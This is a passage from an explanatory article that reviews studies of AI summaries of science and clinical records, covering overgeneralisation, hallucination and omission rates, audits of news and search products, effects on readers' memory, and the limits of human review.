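An odds ratio can be far larger than the ratio of the probabilities. 89% of LLaMA 3.3's plain-prompt summaries were generalised, compared with 20% of the abstracts, a ratio of about 4.5. The odds ratio is (0.89/0.11) / (0.20/0.80), or about 32. Peters and Chin-Yee estimate it at 39 using a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, and they describe the tendency as 39 times greater.

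An odds ratio of 4.85 can likewise correspond to very different percentages:

| Generalised summaries by experts | Generalised summaries by models | Ratio of the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 30% | 68% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. This wording treats odds as probabilities, as the paper's abstract also does. It also broadens the result, because the comparison with experts did not include a Llama model.

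It did not include a Claude model either. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from versions of GPT-4, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from DeepSeek. The odds ratio relative to the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The figure of 4.85 therefore depends heavily on the mix of models, and more Claude summaries might have made it much lower.

The human baseline is still the most useful part of the study because it shows that writers can shorten a clinical article without broadening its claims, at least when they write for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles.

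### Whether a broader claim is an error

In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures changes in wording but does not assess whether the evidence justifies the broader claim. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, while discussion sections routinely generalise. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means, which may require some broadening.

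The study's figures support part of this objection. Of the 100 abstracts from non-medical journals, 88 were generalised (108 in the whole collection minus 20 medical ones), so generics and the present tense are normal in much of science writing. With the plain prompt, the four models tested on the non-medical abstracts generalised in 83% to 91% of their summaries, about the same rate as in the abstracts themselves. The excess generalisation came from summaries of medical abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on those abstracts.

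The results also depend heavily on tense. The paper gives separate counts of each change for four older models, covering eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is expected, because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are. The headline figures therefore mostly measure whether a summary puts any result in the present tense. Recommendations were rare, and with the plain prompt GPT-4 Turbo added them to only 5 of 200 summaries.

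In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek's summary changes the abstract's "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that links weight-loss surgery to fewer cancers. The summary still attributes the finding to the study and limits it to adults with obesity. Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the new wording, but this summary counts just as much as the one that dropped dulaglutide's doses.

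The choice of expert summaries also limits the comparison, because *NEJM Journal Watch* is written by specialists for specialists, and leading medical journals already tend to report results in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketing departments might generalise much more than these specialists. They also did not ask the models to write as experts, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in style that a better prompt could remove.

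The paper accepts that broad claims are sometimes justified and can help the public, but it judges a summary against its source. If a user asks only for a summary, it treats any claim broader than the source as a fault, even if the claim is true. Peters later told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until one notices that it has changed the meaning of the research.

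Under the strict definition of faithfulness, they are right. A result in one group of patients does not guarantee the same result in others, so the source does not entail the general claim. Grawitch's point about discussion sections also does little to justify that claim when a model was given only the abstract, because the model did not have the paper's arguments for generalising. But the strict definition doesn't measure how much harm a change does, which depends on how readers understand the new wording.

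### How readers understand generics

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, to rate 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles. They also ran 50 trials each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants and models rated how widely the finding applied and how credible it was, both on five-point scales.

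The table shows how ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, in points.

| Group | Applies widely | Credible |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A biomedical researcher may therefore mean a generic more narrowly than the public reads it. This supports Peters and Chin-Yee's concern about generics, especially in summaries for the public. Experts in unrelated fields rated generics much as laypeople did, so a doctorate alone doesn't seem to make readers more cautious.

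The study's findings are less encouraging for one remedy proposed in the 2025 paper, a hidden instruction from developers to report results in the past tense. Laypeople also thought that past-tense conclusions applied much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may not stop the public from overgeneralising. Naming the people studied, the dose and the duration would probably be safer.

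The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a significant result of medium size. Of those with a preference, 64% chose "This study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 trials, often because it sounded clear and confident.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models overuse generics because they overestimate how credible generics are. This is possible, but a model's ratings are weak evidence of how it writes. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the generic in only 2 of 50 trials, although an earlier DeepSeek model had generalised in up to 87% of its summaries. The participants also saw each conclusion without the surrounding article, whose details about the study might have led them to apply it less widely.

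### Why asking for accuracy may backfire

Across all models combined, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the plain prompt (odds ratio 1.90). DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 percentage points and LLaMA 3.3's by 4, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7. In the certainty experiments, by contrast, extra instructions reduced distortion.

Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare the result to a psychological effect in which people who try not to think of something think of it more. A prompt that mentions inaccuracies might likewise make them more probable. The certainty experiments are evidence against this. When Belem and colleagues added an instruction not to hallucinate, which also mentions the thing to avoid, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain fell slightly, from 25.8% to 24.6%.

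The share fell further to 19.4% when they also told the models to preserve the degree of certainty. This suggests that an instruction works better if it names the property to keep. The instruction "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't mention tense or scope, so a model can write that a treatment "is" effective and still follow the instruction in its ordinary sense.

The accuracy prompt may also have led to longer summaries. A longer summary has more chances to include a present-tense result, even if the model is no more likely to broaden any particular finding. Comparing rates per claim would show whether length explains the increase.

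A user who wants a summary to keep a study's scope could therefore ask for the population, doses, duration and the authors' level of certainty. Neither study tested this exact prompt.

### Why temperature has opposite effects

The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If a model generalised half of its summaries at 0.7, that share would fall to about 19% at 0. But in the certainty experiments, temperature 0 increased distortion.

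Both results can be correct, because temperature 0 (greedy decoding) picks whichever wording is most probable. Suppose a model summarising a medical abstract gives the past tense a probability of 90% for each finding, because the abstract uses it. If the summary has five findings, sampling from these probabilities will put at least one in the present tense 41% of the time, and temperature 0 never will. But temperature 0 would still drop a hedge if a plain statement were more probable, so it could preserve the tense of a sentence and remove "may" from it.

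The studies also differ in design. Peters and Chin-Yee compared temperature 0 with 0.7 for whole summaries, while Belem and colleagues compared 0 with 1 for single sentences. Only 400 of Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,900 summaries used temperature 0, so the effect might not hold for every model. Measuring scope and certainty in the same outputs at several temperatures would test this explanation most directly, but nobody has done so yet.

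### Newer models and other human writers

There is little evidence on whether the latest models still broaden claims in this way. Grawitch gave Peters and Chin-Yee's own article to ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the three original prompts, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. He notes that a test on one article is only an anecdote. In the certainty experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst at rewriting findings as news, so Claude's good results on scope may not carry over to certainty.

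Other comparisons with human writers reach conflicting conclusions, largely because researchers count background information differently. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on five kinds of material, including science news. The human writers scored higher for faithfulness than all five models. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, although they found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Human writers still led in faithfulness and informativeness when the researchers changed the prompt or the temperature, and their lead grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries that the models could not have seen in training.

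In an automatic check of the same summaries, the human writers scored below the models' average on science news when only the source counted as evidence, though not on the other material. When outside evidence also counted, they scored higher than the models on science news too. This is probably because science writers add background that is true but absent from the research paper.

The same issue affects the most favourable result for models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found unsupported content in 9.6% of the facts in models' summaries of cancer research and 40.6% of those in human ones. A panel of five language models checked each fact against the title and abstract alone. The human summaries were for the general public and the models' were technical, so the human writers had more reason to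 explain terms and add context. The two groups also summarised different papers, and all five judges had written some of the summaries. The result therefore doesn't show that models are more faithful than people doing the same task.

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same questions. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words with references. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered all ten, using abstracts from the medical database PubMed. The specialists then rated answers to questions they had not answered themselves, without knowing who had written each answer, and took off a point for each flaw.

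| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |

Sonnet matched the specialists on correctness, and its small deficits on the other two measures could be due to chance. Each average comes from only 50 ratings of ten answers, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The specialists lost the fewest points for misinterpreting research, and Sonnet lost the fewest for invented content. The raters preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it in 32. In their comments, they valued details such as the dose of a medicine, which the dulaglutide summary also lacked.

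## Audits of summaries in use: clinical records, news and search

In the headache study, specialists and models answered questions set by researchers, whereas an audit examines the kinds of summary people rely on, such as a hospital note or the answer above a list of search results. Some audits test a bare model, which receives only a text and a prompt. Others test a deployed product, which also includes software that selects the text, adds hidden instructions and displays the result. A product can go wrong even if its model summarises perfectly, for instance if the software gives the model the wrong document.

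### Clinical notes

Some doctors use software that drafts a note from a recording of the consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of such software. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 450 notes and found hallucinations in 191, or 1.47%. They also checked 49,590 sentences from the transcripts and found that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712, or 3.45%.

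Changing the prompts and the steps of the process reduced serious errors, and the paper reports that the best versions made fewer than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that sells a tool of this kind, so they have an interest in that result. Each version also produced only about 25 notes on average, with fewer than five serious hallucinations among them, so some versions could have looked better than others by chance. A stronger test would compare notes written by people and by the software on the same consultations.

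An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), tested models on their own, using a sample of 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital between 2012 and 2023. The June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each doctor's note into a discharge summary, with instructions not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Two emergency doctors in training then checked every summary.

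| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Omission of relevant information | 47% | 50% |
| None of these | 33% | 10% |

The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 sometimes guessed at what was missing. The reviewers' comments describe 48 hallucinations by GPT-4, and 15 of them were guesses of this kind. A doctor's real notes have no such gaps. If each of the 15 was the only hallucination in its summary, excluding them would lower the share of GPT-4's summaries containing a hallucination from 42% to 27%. The rate for intact notes is therefore probably between those two figures.

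Another 27 of the 48 concerned what should happen after the patient went home. GPT-4 invented appointments with specialists, advice on when to return to hospital and instructions to keep taking medicines. Discharge summaries usually contain such advice, so a model that has learned the pattern can add it even when the doctor wrote none. These invented details are hard to spot because they look routine.

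Doctors' own notes are not perfect either. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians rated notes for passing a patient to another team on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Physicians' notes averaged 4.90 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while model-written notes averaged 4.52 and 4.06.

### A tool inside the hospital record

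Hospitals now use summarising tools that come with their record-keeping software. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one of these tools, IP Insights, which is part of the widely used Epic record system. Yesil Science, a digital health company, gives the main results in a blog post, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The tool had produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters across seven hospitals.

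The researchers built an automatic checker that split the summaries into single claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' verdicts on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

On the five test summaries, the checker agreed with the physicians on all but nine of 295 claims (96.95%). If it disagreed with physicians equally often on the other summaries, physicians would put the rate between about 9% and 15%. But five summaries are a small sample, and the checker could do worse on other kinds of patient. The blog's statement that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight facts is therefore too definite.

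The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, so an important fact could reach the summary only if it appeared in those notes. A better model would not solve this problem, because the software selects the notes. The summaries did not necessarily leave out 94% of what mattered, since hospital records contain many routine and repetitive notes.

The results also varied when the tool summarised the same encounter again. The two summaries had the same meaning in 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two different summaries can both be faithful if they select different details, but doctors who open the same record at different times may read different accounts of the patient.

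### Why the clinical rates differ

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies, notes that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this variation is unrelated to model quality. The three studies above counted different units (sentences, summaries and claims), and the earlier formula for converting a sentence rate into a summary rate makes their results easier to compare. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

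| Study | What it tested | Published rate | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Versions of a note-writing system | 1.47% of sentences | 35% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 alone | 42% of summaries | 42% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | A product in use | 11.79% of claims | Over 99% |

The notes in the first study had about 29 sentences each, so an error rate of 1.47% per sentence would put errors in about a third of the notes. That is not far below GPT-4's 42%, although the published figures differ by a factor of almost 30. Errors usually cluster, so the true shares in the first and last rows are probably lower. The Epic summaries contained about 60 claims each, so a checker that wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims would flag something in 84% of error-free summaries.

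Omission rates are just as hard to compare, because the two studies used different denominators. The 3.45% rate for the consultation notes is a share of transcript sentences, and amounts to 3.8 omitted sentences per note. GPT-4's 47% in the emergency study is the share of summaries that left out something the reviewers considered relevant. The consultation notes may therefore have omitted more, though the two teams also had different sources and different ideas of what a note needs.

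Hallucination rates also depend on how a study defines hallucination. Williams and colleagues called a wrong statement an inaccuracy if the correct information was in the doctor's note, and a hallucination if it wasn't. They recorded an inaccuracy when GPT-4 reported a positive result for an eye-movement test that had been negative. A study that counted every unsupported statement as a hallucination would put that error in the same category as an invented appointment, and its hallucination rate for GPT-4 would be between 42% and 52%.

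### How much harm the errors could do

An error rate gives a wrong appointment and a wrong diagnosis equal weight, so a senior physician in the emergency study rated each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average rating was 0.57, with 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations.

The low average doesn't rule out serious errors. Nine harmless errors and one rated 6 would average 0.6. One GPT-4 hallucination did score 6. It filled a blank in the note by attributing a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Two omissions scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

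Averaging also treats the steps on the scale as equal, although the step from inconvenience to extra treatment matters less than the step from severe injury to death. A count of serious errors is easier to interpret. In 100 summaries, GPT-4 made three errors that scored 4 or more, but with so few events the long-run rate could be from about one to nine per 100. The ratings also come from a single physician, who judged potential rather than actual harm.

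Asgari and colleagues used a lower threshold, calling an error major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By this standard, 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%) were major. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would miss most major errors, because there were about 64 major omissions per 100 notes and about 19 major hallucinations.

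The studies' different thresholds for a serious error explain part of the gap between 19 serious hallucinations per 100 notes in one study and 1 per 100 summaries in the other. For example, an invented instruction to continue a medicine could affect treatment without threatening permanent harm, so it would count as serious only under the lower threshold.

### News alerts and AI assistants

Apple's summaries of news alerts are a rare example of a product failing at summarisation alone, because the feature only had to shorten the alerts it received and did not search for articles or choose among sources. In December 2024, the iPhone feature, which condensed several notifications into one, wrongly told users that the BBC had reported a suicide attempt by Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries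 for news apps in January 2025.

AI assistants that answer questions about the news have a harder task, because they first have to find their sources. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

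The 45% therefore covers more than hallucinations in summaries. An answer with a missing or misleading attribution counts as a problem even if every statement in it is correct. An assistant can also give an outdated answer by faithfully summarising an old article. Whether the search or the summary failed hardly matters to someone who wants to know what happened, but a developer has to know which one to improve. The broadcasters also have a stake in how assistants use their reporting, although journalists are well qualified to judge whether an answer misrepresents it.

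### Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI Overviews, short answers written by a version of its Gemini model, above its search results. Each answer links to web pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested whether those pages support the answers. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software entered 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States, and Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches.

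The model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of all the linked pages. The table uses three examples from the paper.

| Relation to the linked pages | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | |
| Supported in less specific terms | 4.4% | |
| Pages conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024. One page says 2024 and another 2023. |
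| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. A page says it only loops around it. |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. The pages name other sellers. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Claims in the last category, which the paper calls "omitted", appear in the overview but not in the pages, and they may be true. Where two pages conflict, the overview may have faithfully reported one of them, so that category contains disagreements between sources as well as model errors.

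Of the overviews that the researchers could check, 58% contained at least one of these claims. If errors were independent, an average of 13 claims per overview would have put that share at 78%, so errors cluster here, as in other studies. In 205 overviews, the pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

The 11% rate could be too high for several reasons. The software did not read linked pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that linked to them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages with live information can also change before the software reads them, so a temperature that was correct at the time of the search may not match the weather page hours later. More than half of the claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, failed the check.

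Other features could make the rate too low. The program that split the overviews missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, and nobody checked those. The researchers compared 100 of Grok's verdicts with human ones, but Grok had rated only 20 of those claims as directly supported. That is too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent in that category, which contains most of the claims. A claim also passed if any linked page supported it, even if the link next to it led to a different page.

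The results may also differ for everyday searches, because 37% of the overviews were about sport. Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 topics, at 94.8%, but only 74 overviews were about health.

Like most checks for support, this one does not detect omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of overviews on medical questions, cites earlier research in which the vast majority of overviews on pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards.

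Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. They also found little connection between how credible the sources were and how well they supported the claims, so better sources alone would not remove the unsupported claims. Errors in the sources are a separate problem, which better summarising would not correct.

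### What readers remember

A wrong summary can change what people remember of an event, even one they experienced themselves. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested this by adapting a classic psychological experiment. Participants watched a short animated video in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. One or two days later, they read an AI-generated summary of the video and answered 12 questions about what they had seen.

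SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that, among 328 adults, 83.6% of those given a correct summary remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. Each question had two possible answers, so people who had forgotten and guessed would have been right half the time. Participants' memory of the video was otherwise good, and 96.6% correctly answered whether the scene took place by day or night.

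The gap between the two groups combines two effects, because correct summaries remind people of the right answer and wrong ones mislead them. It therefore doesn't show how many people would have remembered the sign without a summary. The researchers also added the error to the summaries themselves, so the experiment measures how a wrong detail affects memory, not how often models make such errors.

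For that question, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos. Each contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, and 19 of the 20 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. These figures are weak evidence about summaries of text, because a model summarising a video must first recognise what is happening in it. The prompt also asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which encourages a model to pad its summary with doubtful details.

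An earlier experiment with a written source found a weaker effect. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect. With only about 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary.

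Warnings may not offer much protection. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that in the video experiment, it made no difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the summary. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more, but the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they realised. Telling these readers to be sceptical of the summaries would add little, because they already trusted them less than the reviews.

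A summary can also influence people through its emphasis. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries tended to present the products more positively than the reviews did. Checking each claim separately could miss this if a summary repeated the praise accurately but shortened the complaints.

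### What human review catches

Hospitals and software companies often rely on a person to check a summary before anyone acts on it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool built into Epic that drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay, in a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. The pilot covered 100 admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors in training edited a smaller share of the AI-written drafts than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more errors in the AI-written ones.

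One explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust polished machine-written text and overlook its mistakes. Another is that the AI drafts needed fewer stylistic changes, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully someone checked the facts. Either way, light editing is not evidence that a draft is accurate. The pilot also suggests that a second reviewer can find errors the first missed.

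Even a careful reviewer will miss some errors when a summary contains many. If a summary has k errors and the reviewer independently finds each one with probability c, the chance of finding them all is

c^k

A reviewer who finds 80% of errors has an 80% chance of fully correcting a summary that contains one error. If the summary contains seven errors, roughly the number of claims flagged per summary in the Epic audit, the chance falls to 21%, and an average of 1.4 errors remain. Human review is therefore more likely to produce an error-free summary when the model makes fewer errors.

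Checking 60 claims against a long hospital record could take longer than writing the summary by hand. In the Epic evaluation, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification, and 45.3% expected it to make their work more efficient. The last two figures are probably related, because a tool saves little time if its users have to verify everything.

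Links to the original notes make verification faster. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that fills in a fixed list of points for patients with heart failure and links key details to their source documents. In a pilot, physicians often reviewed records more quickly with these summaries, without becoming less accurate. The links help readers check what is in a summary but not find what it omits. The fixed list partly solves this, since readers can see when a listed point is missing, but it doesn't reveal other omissions.

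Reviewers' feedback can also make errors seem rarer than they are, because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Stanford researchers built a tool for writing discharge summaries and introduced it on one hospital unit in August 2025. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports encouraging results: feedback identified some omissions and inaccuracies, but hallucinations were rare and the summaries generally carried a low risk.

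The memory experiment also suggests that when people check a summary of something they witnessed, the summary may already have changed the memory they are checking it against. This could affect a doctor reading a note about a consultation or a police officer reading a draft report. They can reduce the risk by writing down the important points before they read the draft, or by comparing the draft with the recording.

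### Summaries that nobody audits

Audits cover a tiny share of the summaries in use. According to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), clinicians use Epic's summary feature more than 16 million times a month, almost three times as often as in November 2025. The audit by Bodanki and colleagues, which is large for the field, examined 706 summaries. Most AI features of this kind come already switched on in a hospital's existing software, so they may never go through the checks that a separate purchase would require. Idem Labs argues for independent evaluation of such tools, so it has an interest in presenting the lack of it as a serious problem, but its figures still illustrate the difference in scale.

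A sample of that size can measure common errors well but not rare, dangerous ones. If auditors find no serious error in n summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 0.43% for 700 summaries. At 16 million uses a month, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 70,000 summaries with a serious error.

An audit's results also apply to one version of a product, used at particular hospitals with particular patients. A company can change the model, the prompt or the rule for selecting notes without changing the product's name. Xu and colleagues' figures likewise cover 40 days of searches from one place in the United States, and collecting them took considerable engineering work. The team recommends that Google give independent researchers access to data that would make such audits routine.

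Audits rarely track what happens after an error. They count mistakes in a text and sometimes rate their potential harm. But a nurse may correct a wrong dose before anyone gives it, and an omitted test result may delay treatment without anyone connecting the delay to the summary. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. According to Jill Hughes in the trade publication TechTarget, the Stanford researchers warn that companies are adding language models to hospital records faster than anyone is testing their safety. The researchers want evidence of safety before hospitals test the benefits on a large scale.
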